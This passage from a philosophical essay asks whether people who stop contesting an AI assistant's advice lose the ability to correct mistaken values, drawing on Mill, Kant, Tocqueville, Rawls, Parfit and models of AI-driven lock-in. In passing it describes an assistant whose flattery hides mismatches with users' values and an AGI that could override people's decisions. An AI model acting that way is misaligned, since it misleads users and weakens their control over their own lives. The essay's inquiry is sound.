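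Their dispute would come up as soon as anyone told people in Birch that they had lost their autonomy, because contented residents would deny it. Lee (2022), in *Dialogical Answerability and Autonomy Ascription*, recommends an account like Westlund's for cases where people's own experience of their autonomy conflicts with an outsider's verdict. Such an account at least suggests a procedure, since the outsider could put the criticism to the residents and see whether they answer it or forward it to the assistant.

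### Second-order desires and a benevolent AI

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, applies Frankfurt's idea directly to AI. He says autonomous people act on second-order desires, or "what we want to want", whereas animals act on impulse. He then imagines artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do a wide range of human tasks. In his scenario, it far exceeds human intelligence and acts in humanity's best interests. Krook argues that people would still lose their autonomy, because it would be illogical to make their own decisions if doing so left them worse off. He compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a court hands control of someone's affairs to a guardian, and holds that no reward can make up for losing autonomy.

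Krook's appeal to second-order desires doesn't support his conclusion. Someone who has thought about it and wants to want what the AGI recommends is not acting on impulse, and Krook's premise that her life will go better gives her an excellent reason. He doesn't consider such a person, but she is autonomous by the standard he takes from Frankfurt.

Krook relies instead on the example of the happy slave. Defenders of American slavery claimed that slaves were content. Krook answers that nobody in captivity can be truly happy, citing Frederick Douglass's remark that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. But Douglass was correcting people who mistook misery for contentment, so his remark doesn't apply to people who are content and not held captive.

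Krook also defines autonomy as determining the course of one's own life without external control. This definition suits his conclusion much better and resembles Garnett's first-order autonomy. But it needs Garnett's distinction, because taking advice is not in itself being controlled. An AGI that overrode people's decisions would control them, while one that only gave excellent advice would do so, if at all, through their readiness to treat its advice as final.

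Krook's main example supports a different conclusion from the one he draws, because it illustrates the importance of contesting better than that of second-order desires. The singer Britney Spears was under a conservatorship from 2008 to 2021, during which her father controlled her money, her schedule and whether she could marry. Fans campaigned against it, and in June 2021 she told a judge that she wanted her life back. She is much more like the unwilling addict than the willing one. She is also like Tom in Alder, who objected to his mother's insurer and found nobody to hear him. If she had come to think that her father's decisions were not hers to dispute, she would not have made that speech, whatever her theory of autonomy.

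### Which accounts make the loss special

Birch's deference could be faulty without being worse in kind than the town's weakened sense of duty to parents. On Frankfurt's account, each change is judged separately, by whether people wholeheartedly want to be as they are, so there is nothing wrong with residents who are happy with both.

Dworkin's early view and Christman's test imply that some losses of the disposition to contest are not autonomous, but only because of how they came about. If the company manipulated people into deferring, their deference is not autonomous. Neglecting their parents would also not be autonomous if the company had similarly manipulated them into it, so neither account treats agency values differently from other values.

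On Dworkin's later view, losing the capacity for critical reflection is different from other losses, because people without it can no longer ask what they should care about. People who stop caring about their parents can still ask whether they should. But this distinction applies only to losing the capacity, which most of Birch still has.

Garnett's account supports a difference in kind, however the change came about. Caring less about one's parents puts nobody else in charge, but a disposition of practical deference by its nature puts someone else in charge. He adds that such a disposition defeats self-authorship whether or not people find someone to obey, since they either live by another's will or have an independence they never wanted. But the fault he identifies differs from the one in the argument, because it is already present in a single deferential choice and would be just as great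 if outside inspectors promptly reversed every bad change in the town's other values.

Westlund comes closest to defending line 6. She allows that obscure outside forces shape people's values, but says that a person who holds herself answerable has "domesticated" those forces, because the resulting commitments are subject to her review. An answerable person might therefore still revise a bad value. If she loses her answerability, none of her values are subject to review, including the value she places on deferring. This is very close to the self-entrenchment and later-correction claims, applied to one person. However, Westlund is describing a condition of autonomy and makes no prediction, so a person could be answerable, hear every objection, and still keep her worst values for life.

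People who are content to defer raise another difficulty, which comes from the definition of correction. If people in Birch would still approve of their deference on informed reflection, its persistence is not a failure of correction, and line 4 describes a stable state that needs no correcting. Line 5 still holds, because the same people might, on reflection, be appalled at how seldom they visit their parents, and their deference would still get in the way of changing that. Their choice to defer could be fully autonomous and still lead them to lose something they would want back.

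## Why choices that remove later choice are treated as special

Even a choice that passes every test of procedural autonomy may be objectionable if it removes the means of reversing it. Philosophers developed several arguments for this view long before people took advice from AI. Some rest partly on predictions that dependence tends to last, or that errors survive once people stop disputing them. Others conclude only that nobody has the right to make such a choice, which leaves open what would happen if someone did.

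### Why errors need someone to dispute them

In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill (1859) asks why human opinions and conduct are on the whole as sensible as they are. He gives little credit to intelligence, because he thinks ninety-nine people in a hundred can't judge a question that isn't self-evident, and the hundredth is only better by comparison. His explanation is that people can correct their mistakes "by discussion and experience". Experience alone is not enough, because few facts are clear without discussion. Mill concludes that we can rely on human judgment only if the means of correcting it are always at hand.

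This is close to premise 1 of the argument about AI, that people reliably correct a bad value change only if enough of them are disposed to contest it. It also supports the later-correction claim, because mistakes persist when discussion stops, even if new facts turn up. In Birch, the nurse remarks that Sunday visitors have halved, but no real discussion follows.

However, Mill's estimate that only one person in a hundred judges well weakens the contrast between the towns. If he is right, most people in Alder contribute little to its corrections, and Birch might manage with a handful of objectors, provided the rest listened to them. Mill adds that people who lack confidence in their own judgment usually trust "the world", by which each means a party, a sect or a class. His contemporaries therefore deferred heavily too, but to groups that contradicted each other, whereas almost everyone in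 Birch asks the same assistant.

Mill defended the freedom to contradict received opinion, and Birch has that freedom. Mill's reasoning shows why it isn't enough, since an objection corrects nothing until somebody makes it. One of his examples suggests a remedy that doesn't depend on anyone wanting to object. Before the Catholic Church declared someone a saint, it heard from a "devil's advocate", whose job was to argue against the candidate.

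Kant had already drawn a moral conclusion from a similar premise in *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784). He asks whether a body of clergymen may swear to keep a creed unchanged forever, and so act as permanent guardians of the body's members and, through them, of the people.

1. A creed that one generation settles may contain errors, and later generations can remove them only if they are free to question it in public.
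2. An oath never to alter the creed would take away that freedom.
3. Human nature has a vocation to make progress in knowledge, so a people could not impose such an oath on itself.
4. So the oath is void, whatever rulers or treaties confirm it, and later generations may reject it.

The first two lines support the later-correction claim, but only where somebody forbids objections. That case is closer to Tom's problem with the insurer than to Birch's. Line 4 is purely moral. Declaring an oath void frees people who resented it, but nobody in Birch swore an oath.

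Kant also argues that a duty to obey is not a duty to stop arguing. An officer on duty has to carry out an order but may publish criticism of it as a scholar, and a citizen has to pay a tax but may argue in print that it is unjust. By this standard, people in Birch could follow the assistant's advice every time and do nothing wrong, as long as they kept arguing about it in public.

### The slavery contract

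Mill wants the law to leave people alone in matters that concern only themselves. He makes an exception for a man who sells himself into slavery, because that choice takes away his freedom to make later ones.

1. We leave people's voluntary choices alone out of regard for their liberty.
2. A voluntary choice is also evidence that the person finds the result at least bearable, and he keeps supplying that evidence as long as he stays voluntarily.
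3. A man who sells himself gives up all later use of his liberty, and his remaining a slave is no evidence that slavery suits him.
4. So the reasons for leaving people alone don't cover the sale, and the law need not recognise it.

This conclusion is moral and gives little support to either claim about correction. The law and his master keep the slave in his condition, and he may still dispute his master's judgment every day of his life. In Birch, nobody would stop residents from ignoring the assistant, but once they stopped thinking of its conclusions as theirs to dispute, their continued acceptance would be weak evidence that the arrangement suited them. Staying is good evidence of that only if leaving would occur to a person. Premise 2 therefore undermines a defence of their deference in Mill's terms, as a condition in which they voluntarily remain.

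Gerald Dworkin built a wider principle on Mill's passage. As Sneddon explains, Dworkin thought the contract should be disallowed mainly to preserve the person's liberty to make future choices, and he used this to justify some paternalism, or interference with people for their own good. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus paternalism*, objects to such justifications. He distinguishes freedom, the opportunity to act on one's desires, from autonomy, the right to make voluntary choices about one's own life and take responsibility for the results. Stopping the sale may leave the man with more choices later, but it prevents him from making his own decision now. The same objection would apply to a council that made everyone in Birch spend one day a week without the assistant, but not to one that only tried to persuade them.

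The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery, writing, "I believe that it would." Layman, in *Nozick, Self-Ownership, and the Problem of Self-Enslavement*, notes that Nozick later said he had never been convinced by this position but could not see how to avoid it. Layman thinks Nozick's own view that persons are inviolable offers a way out, because it rules out enslaving anyone, including oneself.

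*The Libertarian Case for Slavery* (Philmore, 1982) defends voluntary slavery contracts. "J. Philmore" was a pseudonym of David Ellerman, who explains in *The Libertarian Case for Slavery (A Spoof on Nozick)* that he wrote the article ironically, to make liberals face the arguments for inalienable rights. Its arguments for slavery still need answers. An employee sells labour by the week and a voluntary slave would sell it by the lifetime, so the two contracts differ mainly in length. A worker with no property who dreads unemployment might reasonably want to trade a lifetime's labour for lifelong security. If lifelong commitments are invalid in themselves, so is marriage until death. And a slave could leave at any time by paying damages, for example by returning a proportionate share of the gold he received.

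Philmore concedes a good deal to Mill on that last point by adding a way out to make the contract respectable, whereas the man in Mill's example gives up any future use of his liberty. Even with a way out, the contract would give little protection to a slave who had come to think, as people in Birch do, that leaving was not up to him.

### Judgment that weakens with disuse

Dependence could last without any oath or contract if it wore away the abilities people need to end it. Tocqueville feared this would happen to democracies. In *Democracy in America* (1840), he imagined a mild, elected government that looks after its citizens' comfort and closely manages their work, pleasures and inheritances. He wrote that it would resemble a parent if it prepared people for adulthood, but that it tries to keep them children.

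1. People keep the ability to think and act for themselves by using it in everyday affairs.
2. A government that manages those affairs for them leaves few occasions to use it.
3. Elections are too rare to make up for this.
4. So people gradually lose the ability.
5. They need the same ability to choose good rulers.
6. So they can't rely on their votes to get them out of their dependence.

The self-entrenchment claim is that losing the disposition to contest AI also removes the means of recovering it. The argument also depends on a prediction about habit that evidence could refute. Tocqueville thought the danger lay mainly in small matters, because interference in them is daily and affects everyone. If he was right, Birch's daily questions about boilers and bus times may have done more to make it deferential than its rare, large questions about parents.

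Tocqueville writes about people losing their faculties, and Ruth still has hers. But he also says that daily interference can lead people to "surrender the exercise of their will", and this could happen even to someone whose abilities are intact.

Mill similarly argued that citizens should sit on juries and run local affairs even if officials would do the work better, because a free constitution depends on the habits citizens acquire by doing so. He also feared a government that employed all the ablest people, since the public outside it would lack the practical experience to criticise it. He thought this problem would get worse as the administration became more efficient. The same reasoning suggests that an excellent AI assistant could do more damage than a poor one, because people would have less reason to practise judging for themselves.

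Kant describes how an individual becomes dependent. A minor, in his sense, can't use his own understanding without another's direction. This is comfortable, since he can leave understanding to a book, conscience to a pastor and his diet to a doctor. He grows fond of it, and for the time being he really can't think for himself, because nobody ever let him try.

Yet Kant did not expect a whole society to stay like this. He thought a public that has its freedom will almost inevitably enlighten itself, because a few people, even among the guardians, will always think for themselves and spread the habit. Birch has its freedom, so Kant would presumably expect it to recover, though slowly.

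Tocqueville was less hopeful but also doubted that the arrangement could last. He called a free constitution set over a dependent people a "short-lived monster". He expected bad rulers and inept voters to ruin it soon, after which the nation would either create freer institutions or submit to a single master. The path to freer institutions therefore depends on government failing visibly. An unelected assistant that keeps giving sensible advice might never provoke such a crisis.

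Some of Tocqueville's remedies would also fail in Birch, because they depend on someone complaining and nobody there does. He points out that courts act only when asked but must hear even the humblest person who asks, and that a free press lets an oppressed citizen appeal to the whole nation. He also recommends voluntary associations and local bodies made up of private citizens. These look more promising, because residents would practice deciding things together before anyone had a grievance.

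### The interest in revising one's aims

The modern version of the argument depends less on predictions of decline. In *Revisability and Rational Choice*, Buchanan (1975) defends the political philosopher John Rawls against his critics. He argues that people need liberty to form a conception of the good (a view of what is worth pursuing in life) and to revise it in an informed way. Buchanan ties Mill's case for liberty to each person's search for happiness, but in Buchanan's own version, people have an interest in revision even if they put neither happiness nor themselves first.

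In his 1981 lecture *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, Rawls imagines representatives who choose principles of justice without knowing which values the people they act for hold. The representatives do know that people can form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. They have reason to protect this capacity as a means, because anyone's present way of life may need revision, perhaps major revision. The capacity can also be part of a good life in itself, since some people want to understand why their aims are worth having rather than take them ready-made from society.

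Rawls and Buchanan give one clear sense in which losing the disposition to contest AI could be worse than losing thrift. A person who stops valuing thrift loses one value, but a person who loses the ability to revise their aims loses something that is useful whatever those aims are, and most useful when they are mistaken. Economists find a similar option value in reversible decisions. But Rawls and Buchanan reach a moral conclusion about what to protect. They don't predict that people who lost the ability would fail to regain it, so they don't support the self-entrenchment claim. They come closer to assuming the later-correction claim, since the ability matters as a means only if people would revise their aims less well without it.

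Rawls would not criticise Birch either. He says that people who take their ends on faith or from custom "are not to be criticized for this", because a liberal society doesn't rank conceptions of the good that stay within the limits of justice. His representatives protect the liberty to revise one's aims, and Birch still has all of that liberty. Defenders of the argument about AI have to show that people also have an interest in remaining ready to use it. They can start from Rawls's view that adequately exercising the capacity to revise one's aims, and not just having it, is a means to a person's good.

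### Vows, the mast and the Russian nobleman

People often close off options on purpose and are glad they did. Buying a house or having children together would be risky for a couple if either partner might leave on a whim, and part of what each gives the other is the assurance of staying. A nun may value her vows because they are final.

Wilhelm von Humboldt thought that contracts for personal services should bind people only for a limited time, and that either spouse should be able to end a marriage by declaring that they want to. Mill largely agrees about the law but thinks Humboldt oversimplifies, because someone who encourages another person to build a life around a promise takes on moral obligations to that person, and parents have obligations to their children.

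Marriage rules out some options but leaves both spouses able to judge it a mistake and say so. A vow of obedience is closer to Birch's deference, because a monk who takes it agrees to accept his superior's decisions about much of his life. But Catholic orders require years of preparation before final vows, and the Church can release people from those vows afterwards.

Some people bind themselves because they distrust their own later judgment. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew block their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas to be released until the ship had passed. A *Ulysses contract* works the same way. For example, a psychiatric patient may ask doctors in advance to treat him during a future episode even if he refuses at the time.

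In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) explains why the crew may ignore the pleas. Normally, the person who received a promise can release the one who made it, however the promise was worded. If a general orders an attack at dawn, tells the troops to disregard any later order to the contrary, and then orders a retreat, the troops should retreat. The exceptions are cases in which something clouds the person's judgment, such as addiction, severe pain or extraordinary temptation.

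Parfit's own example is harder, because no one's judgment is impaired. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit vast estates in a few years. He wants to give the land to the peasants but fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should regard the man who asks as only his "corrupted later self". In middle age, he asks. Parfit thinks she might plausibly refuse, out of loyalty to the young man she married.

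The nobleman's case complicates the argument about AI, because he gives up a later choice in order to defeat a value change that he would reject. He has in effect arranged his own correction and put his wife in charge of it, so removing later choice doesn't always obstruct correction. The case also shows a gap in the definition of correction, which refers to what "the people concerned" would reject on informed reflection without saying when. The young man would reject the change, but the middle-aged man might reflect just as carefully and approve of it. Birch's residents of ten years ago and its residents today could disagree about their deference in the same way.

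*Parfit and the Russians* (Beck 1989) argues that the nobleman's plan fails on Parfit's own principles. On Parfit's account, the older man can't release his wife from her promise because he is, in a sense, a different self from the one she made it to. But then the young man had no right to give away land that this different self would inherit, since one person's promise can't bind another. Parfit grants some force to the objection that a person can commit only his present self. By his reasoning, the wife might even count as the young man's widow. Beck adds that she has also changed over twenty years, so her promise has weakened too.

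Elsewhere in the book, Parfit compares a person's future selves to future generations, who "have no vote" and whose interests need protection. The comparison supports Kant's view that one age may not bind the next more than it supports the nobleman's position. Kant's point applies in Birch without any theory of personal identity, because even if residents freely gave up contesting the assistant, their children never made that choice.

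### What separates good self-binding from the loss in Birch

The examples differ in how much people give up, for how long, for what purpose and who can release them.

| Case | What people give up | For how long | Purpose | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulysses | Freedom to move and give orders | Until the ship passes the Sirens | Hearing the song and surviving | The crew |
| Russian nobleman | Control of his estates | For life | Giving the land to the peasants | His wife |
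| Marriage with a right to divorce | Some choices about partners, home and money | For life or until divorce | A shared life | Either spouse, through a court |
| Slavery contract that Mill rejects | All later use of their liberty | For life | Whatever they get in return | The master |
| Birch | Disputing the assistant's conclusions | No fixed term | None that anyone chose | The residents, who don't think it is their place |

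Good self-binding need not meet every condition. The nobleman's arrangement has no time limit, but it covers only his land, and his wife can revoke it. In Birch, the failure to contest the assistant has no limit on scope or time and no chosen purpose. Nobody there decided to stop contesting it, so residents never had a chance to review the terms.

People in Birch formally have the power of release, so the problem with it is less obvious. Ulysses could rely on his crew because they couldn't hear the song, and the nobleman could rely on his wife as long as she kept his ideals. In each case, the power belonged to someone whose judgment was unaffected by whatever threatened the man's own. Almost everyone in Birch has lived with the same assistant for ten years, so residents have nobody in the crew's position.

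These conditions affect the two claims about correction differently. A fixed term that really ends the deference makes the self-entrenchment claim false. A narrow scope limits the later-correction claim, because people can still correct changes in their other values. An outsider who can release people from the deference could defeat both claims by restoring their readiness to contest AI. A known purpose lets people tell when an arrangement is failing, though it does not reverse the deference.

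Suppose Birch's families were quarrelling bitterly over who should look after their parents. They vote to follow the assistant's advice on this for five years, while staying free to criticise it. A panel of people who don't use the assistant will then review the results, and can end the arrangement early. During those years, the families might follow the advice as faithfully as people in Birch do now. Kant would probably have allowed this. He accepts a binding order for a short, fixed time if people may still publish their criticisms, and he lets a person postpone enlightenment for a while but never renounce it. But the plan depends heavily on the panel. If the town instead asked the assistant whether to continue, the families could go on deferring to it as before, even though the five years had formally ended.

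## How less contesting slows or stops correction

A town that renews its deference every five years on the assistant's advice might never choose differently, even though none of its choices is permanent. The harm depends partly on how long the town's mistakes last. Philosophers have tried to define what makes a state of society last, and economists have explained why lasting mistakes do more harm than temporary ones. More recently, AI researchers have built mathematical models in which advice from AI delays or prevents correction.

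### What makes a state last

*AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) defines a feature of society as locking in at a certain time if its long-run fate was notably uncertain to a well-informed forecaster before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. The paper uses the term *global value lock-in* for when all powerful actors come to hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt values outside that set.

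By this definition, a society can be locked in and still change a great deal. Birch's customs might change every year with the assistant's advice, while the habit of accepting that advice stays the same.

The philosopher William MacAskill adopts much of this account in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on whether events this century could shape the very distant future. He finds the term "lock-in" awkward because it suggests a state that nobody can escape. In some of the cases he most wants the term to cover, the people in power could change their society at any time but never will. Birch is similar on a small scale, since its residents could overrule the assistant tomorrow.

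MacAskill also imagines future technology that lets people choose their preferences precisely. Someone might use it to become obedient to a favourite religious teacher and to want to stay that way, which would protect the obedience from later change. Ruth, who is proud of deferring, has a milder version of this preference, but a bad enough mistake or a conversation with her sister might still change her mind.

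MacAskill is interested in effects that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, far longer than ten years in one town, but he argues that a short period of control can grow into a very long one. Leaders who are secure for ten years can use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". Birch's deference could similarly last just long enough for children to grow up without ever seeing an adult argue with the assistant, and those children might be even harder to persuade. However, MacAskill's leaders are trying to stay in power, while nobody in Birch is working to keep the town deferential, which weakens the comparison.

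*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree. An effect may fade once people stop causing it, or people may deliberately reverse it. Losing the disposition to contest AI mainly removes deliberate reversal, since values can still change back by luck.

Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. Even if a correction leads to a complete recovery, people don't get back what they lost while waiting for it, so it matters how long the correction takes, as well as whether it comes.

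### What the ability to reverse a mistake is worth

Economists measure the value of reversibility as quasi-option value, the gain from putting off an irreversible decision until better information arrives. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest that people could either keep or clear for farming. They know what the farmland would produce but not what the forest is worth. In the chapter's invented numbers, keeping the forest for good is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140 in either case. Waiting to find out therefore guarantees at least 140, whereas committing to keep the forest could yield only 60. Clearing it immediately would rule out the 320.

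The same reasoning applies to a town that tries something new. Suppose a town changes how it looks after old people, with an even chance that the change is good or bad. A good change is worth 10 points a year and a bad one costs 10 points a year. After one year, everyone can see which it is. Over ten years, a town that can drop a bad change expects to gain

$$0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times (-10) = 45 \text{ points.}$$

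A town that can't reverse the change has an expected gain of zero, because the 100 points it might gain and the 100 it might lose cancel out. Both towns face the same change and the same odds, so the ability to go back is worth 45 points.

The gain from waiting requires uncertainty, something irreversible and a chance to learn. The OECD chapter notes that people gain nothing by waiting if they can never learn the answer. They also gain nothing if they learn it but don't act on it, so Birch should expect no gain, just like a town that can't reverse its decision.

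*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* raises a related worry about some people's hope that later generations will decide wisely whether to settle space. If those generations are indifferent or malicious, leaving the choice open to them is worth little, because their preferences will be unlike the ones we would have on reflection. In Birch, the option can lose its value even if nobody is malicious, because people may never consider using it.

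MacAskill's remedy for lock-in has the same weak point. In passages of his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that appear in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he proposes a "long reflection", a safe and stable period, perhaps lasting centuries, in which people debate what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. He also wants people to keep as many options open as possible. A society that had left all its judgments to an AI could keep every option open for centuries without having the debate. His later series for Forethought lists explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open. These would suit Birch better, because they end by default, without anyone having to object.

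Option value doesn't always favour holding back. Hanemann explains in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) that Arrow and Fisher, the economists who introduced the idea, assumed that information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. But people may have to use an AI assistant to find out what it does to them. If so, a town that refuses to try one learns nothing by waiting, and would learn more from a trial it is able and willing to end.

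The size of the gain also varies. The OECD chapter cites work on Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. It also cites a survey of 158 people about water quality in an Iowa lake, in which the cost of giving up the chance to learn first was more than three-quarters of what people would pay. So a defender of the argument about AI can't assume that the gain is large, and also has to show that losing the disposition to contest makes mistakes persist.

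### How trust can fix a false belief

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) look for such lasting mistakes in how people and language models influence each other. Developers train a model on what people write, the model's answers influence what people think, and developers train the next version on what those people then write. Qiu and colleagues suspect that this loop makes existing beliefs more entrenched and less varied.

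The first analysis of the loop is a mathematical model in which a group of people and one AI adviser all try to estimate the same unknown number. At every step, each person takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement and tells the adviser what they now believe and how sure they are. The adviser combines the reports and sends back the result.

The group goes wrong by counting the same evidence twice. Each person treats the adviser's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier opinion. This mistake makes them more confident, and when they report that extra confidence to the adviser, its next answer to them includes it.

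Let $N$ be the size of the group, including the adviser. Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight the adviser gives to each person's report, and $\lambda_2$ the weight each person gives to the adviser's, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other's report as much as one's own. If $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$ is 1 or less, everybody's estimate converges on the truth. If it is above 1, the group is certain to settle on a false answer. With 100 people and an adviser, the group fails whenever both weights are above 0.1, so it can fail even if the people and the adviser heavily discount each other's reports. Qiu and colleagues add that large groups don't automatically fail, because people tend to trust each member less as a group grows.

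People in this group never stop measuring. Above the threshold, however, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while the confidence that comes from measuring grows only at a steady rate, so each new measurement counts for less than the last. This is a warning for Alder as well as Birch, since people who keep checking the facts can still make an error permanent if they misjudge where the assistant's confidence comes from. The warning applies most clearly to questions of fact, because people can't measure duties.

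Qiu and colleagues then ran a simulation in which a small language model played 100 people and the authority they consulted. The simulated people started with opinions from a Reddit forum on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority saw everyone's opinions and sent out a combined statement, and the people updated their views according to how much the researchers had told them to trust it. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme of the scale, around 0.1 or 0.9. No new evidence entered the discussion, so the simulation could not show whether evidence would have moved people back from the extremes. Qiu and colleagues suggest including new evidence in future simulations.

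Their third test used WildChat, a year-long record of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT on a mirror site. They measured the diversity of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on ideas about morality, politics and religion. Diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. In their main analysis, the trend turned downward on all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, although other measures gave mixed results for one of those dates. When they followed the heaviest 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

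Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't sure why the drops occurred. Even if updates caused them, a narrower range of ideas in messages to a chatbot doesn't show that people's values changed, let alone that they changed in a way people can't reverse. The mathematics is more useful for the argument about AI because it shows that too much trust can prevent correction even among people who are still learning.

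### Values, advice and experience

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model values directly. They work at Google DeepMind and are interested in personal assistants that learn what their users value. An assistant that does this well may hold people to the values they had when it learned them. The full model includes friends' influence and random changes of mind, but two of its rules are enough to show how an error lasts:

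$$\frac{dV}{dt} = a(M - V) + w(E - V), \qquad \frac{dM}{dt} = l(V - M).$$

$V$ stands for the user's values, $M$ for the assistant's picture of them, and $E$ for the values that experience would teach her. Under the first rule, $V$ moves towards $M$ at a rate set by $a$, the strength of the assistant's influence, and towards $E$ at a rate set by $w$, how strongly she learns from experience. Under the second, $M$ moves towards the current $V$ at a rate set by $l$.

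Suppose conditions change suddenly, so that $E$ jumps while $V$ and $M$ stay where they were. As she learns from experience, her values start to move towards the new $E$. This opens a gap between her values and the assistant's picture of her, so the assistant's influence pulls her values back.

Tomašev and colleagues call one result of this arrangement a *trust trap*. In their model, the chance that a user relies on the assistant depends on how closely $M$ matches $V$, not on how well either matches $E$. If her values and the assistant's picture of them go out of date together, she sees no mismatch and keeps using it as before. Flattery makes the trap harder to escape by hiding any mismatch that does exist.

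The trust trap is stronger for people who learn less. After a one-unit jump in $E$, with $a = 0.3$, $l = 0.1$ and the paper's usual setting for how sensitive people are to a mismatch, the chance that a user with $w = 0.1$ uses the assistant never falls below about 85%. With $w = 0.01$, it never falls below 99%, because she changes so slowly that the assistant's picture of her is almost always right. In the basic model, though, the assistant's pull on her is the same however often she uses it. The trust trap therefore explains why people stay with an assistant, while $a$ and $w$ determine how long their errors last.

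### How long an error lasts

To work out how fast the gap between $V$ and $E$ closes, look for solutions of the two rules that shrink at a constant rate. That rate is $-s$, where $s$ solves

$$s^2 + (a + l + w)s + lw = 0.$$

There are two solutions, and the one closer to zero determines how quickly the error shrinks in the long run. The error's half-life, the time it takes to halve, is $\ln 2$ divided by the slower rate. With $l = 0.1$, the half-lives in steps are as follows.

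| | $w = 0.1$ | $w = 0.01$ | $w = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI influence ($a = 0$) | 7 | 69 | Never halves |
| AI influence ($a = 0.3$) | 33 | 282 | Never halves |

These are long-run figures. With AI influence, the first halving after the jump is a little quicker, taking about 24 and 275 steps, because the assistant exerts no pull on the user's values until they begin to move.

In this example, AI influence makes the error last roughly four or five times as long, and cutting $w$ to a tenth makes it last roughly nine or ten times as long. Only $w = 0$ stops correction altogether, because $V$ and $M$ then agree after the jump and nothing moves either of them. Tomašev and colleagues prove that if $w$ and the other rates are all above zero, every error eventually dies away, however strong the assistant's influence.

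That proof changes the meaning of one of their more alarming results. They gave simulated users a very large jump in $E$ at step 30 and stopped the simulation at step 150. Users under weak AI influence recovered quickly, but those under strong influence were still trapped in values that no longer suited their conditions when it ended. If the other settings were the paper's usual ones, the formula gives the second group a half-life of about 89 steps. They would have been well on the way to recovery by step 150 and would eventually have recovered.

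In the model of Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, the group never recovers above the threshold, although everyone keeps taking measurements. The results differ because a user in the model of Tomašev and colleagues always gives experience the same weight, $w$, while people in Qiu and colleagues' model become so sure of themselves that new evidence hardly counts. If long reliance on an assistant makes people more certain as well as more deferential, the half-lives in the table are too short.

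### Reading w as the disposition to contest

Tomašev and colleagues define $w$ as people's adaptability to their environment and don't say what it consists of. Reading $w$ as the disposition to contest AI, with Alder at 0.1 and Birch at 0.01 or lower, is an interpretation added to the model. It fits Birch, where the nurse's remark about Sunday visitors is the kind of experience that $E$ represents and changes nothing. But people could learn a great deal from experience without disputing anything the assistant told them, or dispute everything and learn nothing.

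Tomašev and colleagues use $E$ for the values that best fit current conditions, meaning that people who hold them do better. They don't claim that these values are morally right, and they point out that conditions can change for the worse, for example when a society erodes human rights. An assistant that held people to their older values might then be protective. The half-lives therefore describe correction only if experience teaches people roughly what informed reflection would. That may be true of thrift but is less obvious for duties to parents.

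$E$ may also move towards the error. Tomašev and colleagues consider a version in which institutions gradually adapt to whatever people value. If Birch builds more care homes and its employers stop giving time off for family visits, the weakened sense of duty will fit the town better every year, and the measured error will shrink even though nobody has corrected anything.

A low $w$ need not come from a lost disposition either. In another version of the model, people get part of their picture of the world through the assistant. If the assistant supplies a fraction $f$ of it, their effective $w$ falls to $(1 - f)w$ and the assistant's effective influence rises to $a + fw$. A user with Alder's $w$ of 0.1 who gets nine-tenths of her picture this way has a half-life of about 345 steps, compared with 282 for a user with a $w$ of 0.01 who sees the world for herself. The first user might be ready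 to object but never hear that the number of visitors has halved.

The half-lives also assume that the assistant's picture contains the same error as the user's values. If a user's values change suddenly for some other reason, such as a persuasive new friend, while the assistant's picture of her is still correct, the assistant's influence pulls her back. With $a = 0.3$ and $l = 0.1$, she returns three-quarters of the way even if $w$ is zero. This doesn't help Birch, because its values drifted over ten years and the assistant's picture of them drifted too.

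Conditions that never stop changing make slow learning more serious. If $E$ moves at a constant speed, people never quite catch up, and they end up trailing it by

$$\frac{a + l}{lw} \times \text{the speed of } E.$$

With $a = 0.3$ and $l = 0.1$, people with $w = 0.1$ stay 40 steps behind, and those with $w = 0.01$ stay 400 steps behind. Each error is still being corrected, but new errors keep appearing, so a town that corrects slowly is always acting on values that suited it long ago.

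### When the disposition itself can collapse

So far $w$ has stayed fixed, so the model can't represent the self-entrenchment claim. An illustrative extension, which is not part of the work of Tomašev and colleagues, adds a rule for the disposition itself. Let $c$ be a town's disposition to contest, from 0 for none to 1 for full readiness. Set $w = 0.1c$, and let $c$ change at a rate proportional to

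$$c(c - 0.4)(1 - c) + g,$$

where $g$ is restoration from outside, meaning anything that revives the disposition without relying on people who already have it. Nobody has measured these numbers. The rule is simply an easy way to express the thought that people learn to argue by seeing others argue, so that the habit spreads when it is common and dies out when it is rare.

Without restoration ($g = 0$), readiness has a tipping point at 0.4. A town above it returns to full readiness, where its errors have a half-life of 33 steps if $a = 0.3$ and $l = 0.1$. A town below it loses its disposition completely, and any error that appears after that is permanent. Both of the argument's claims about correction then hold in full.

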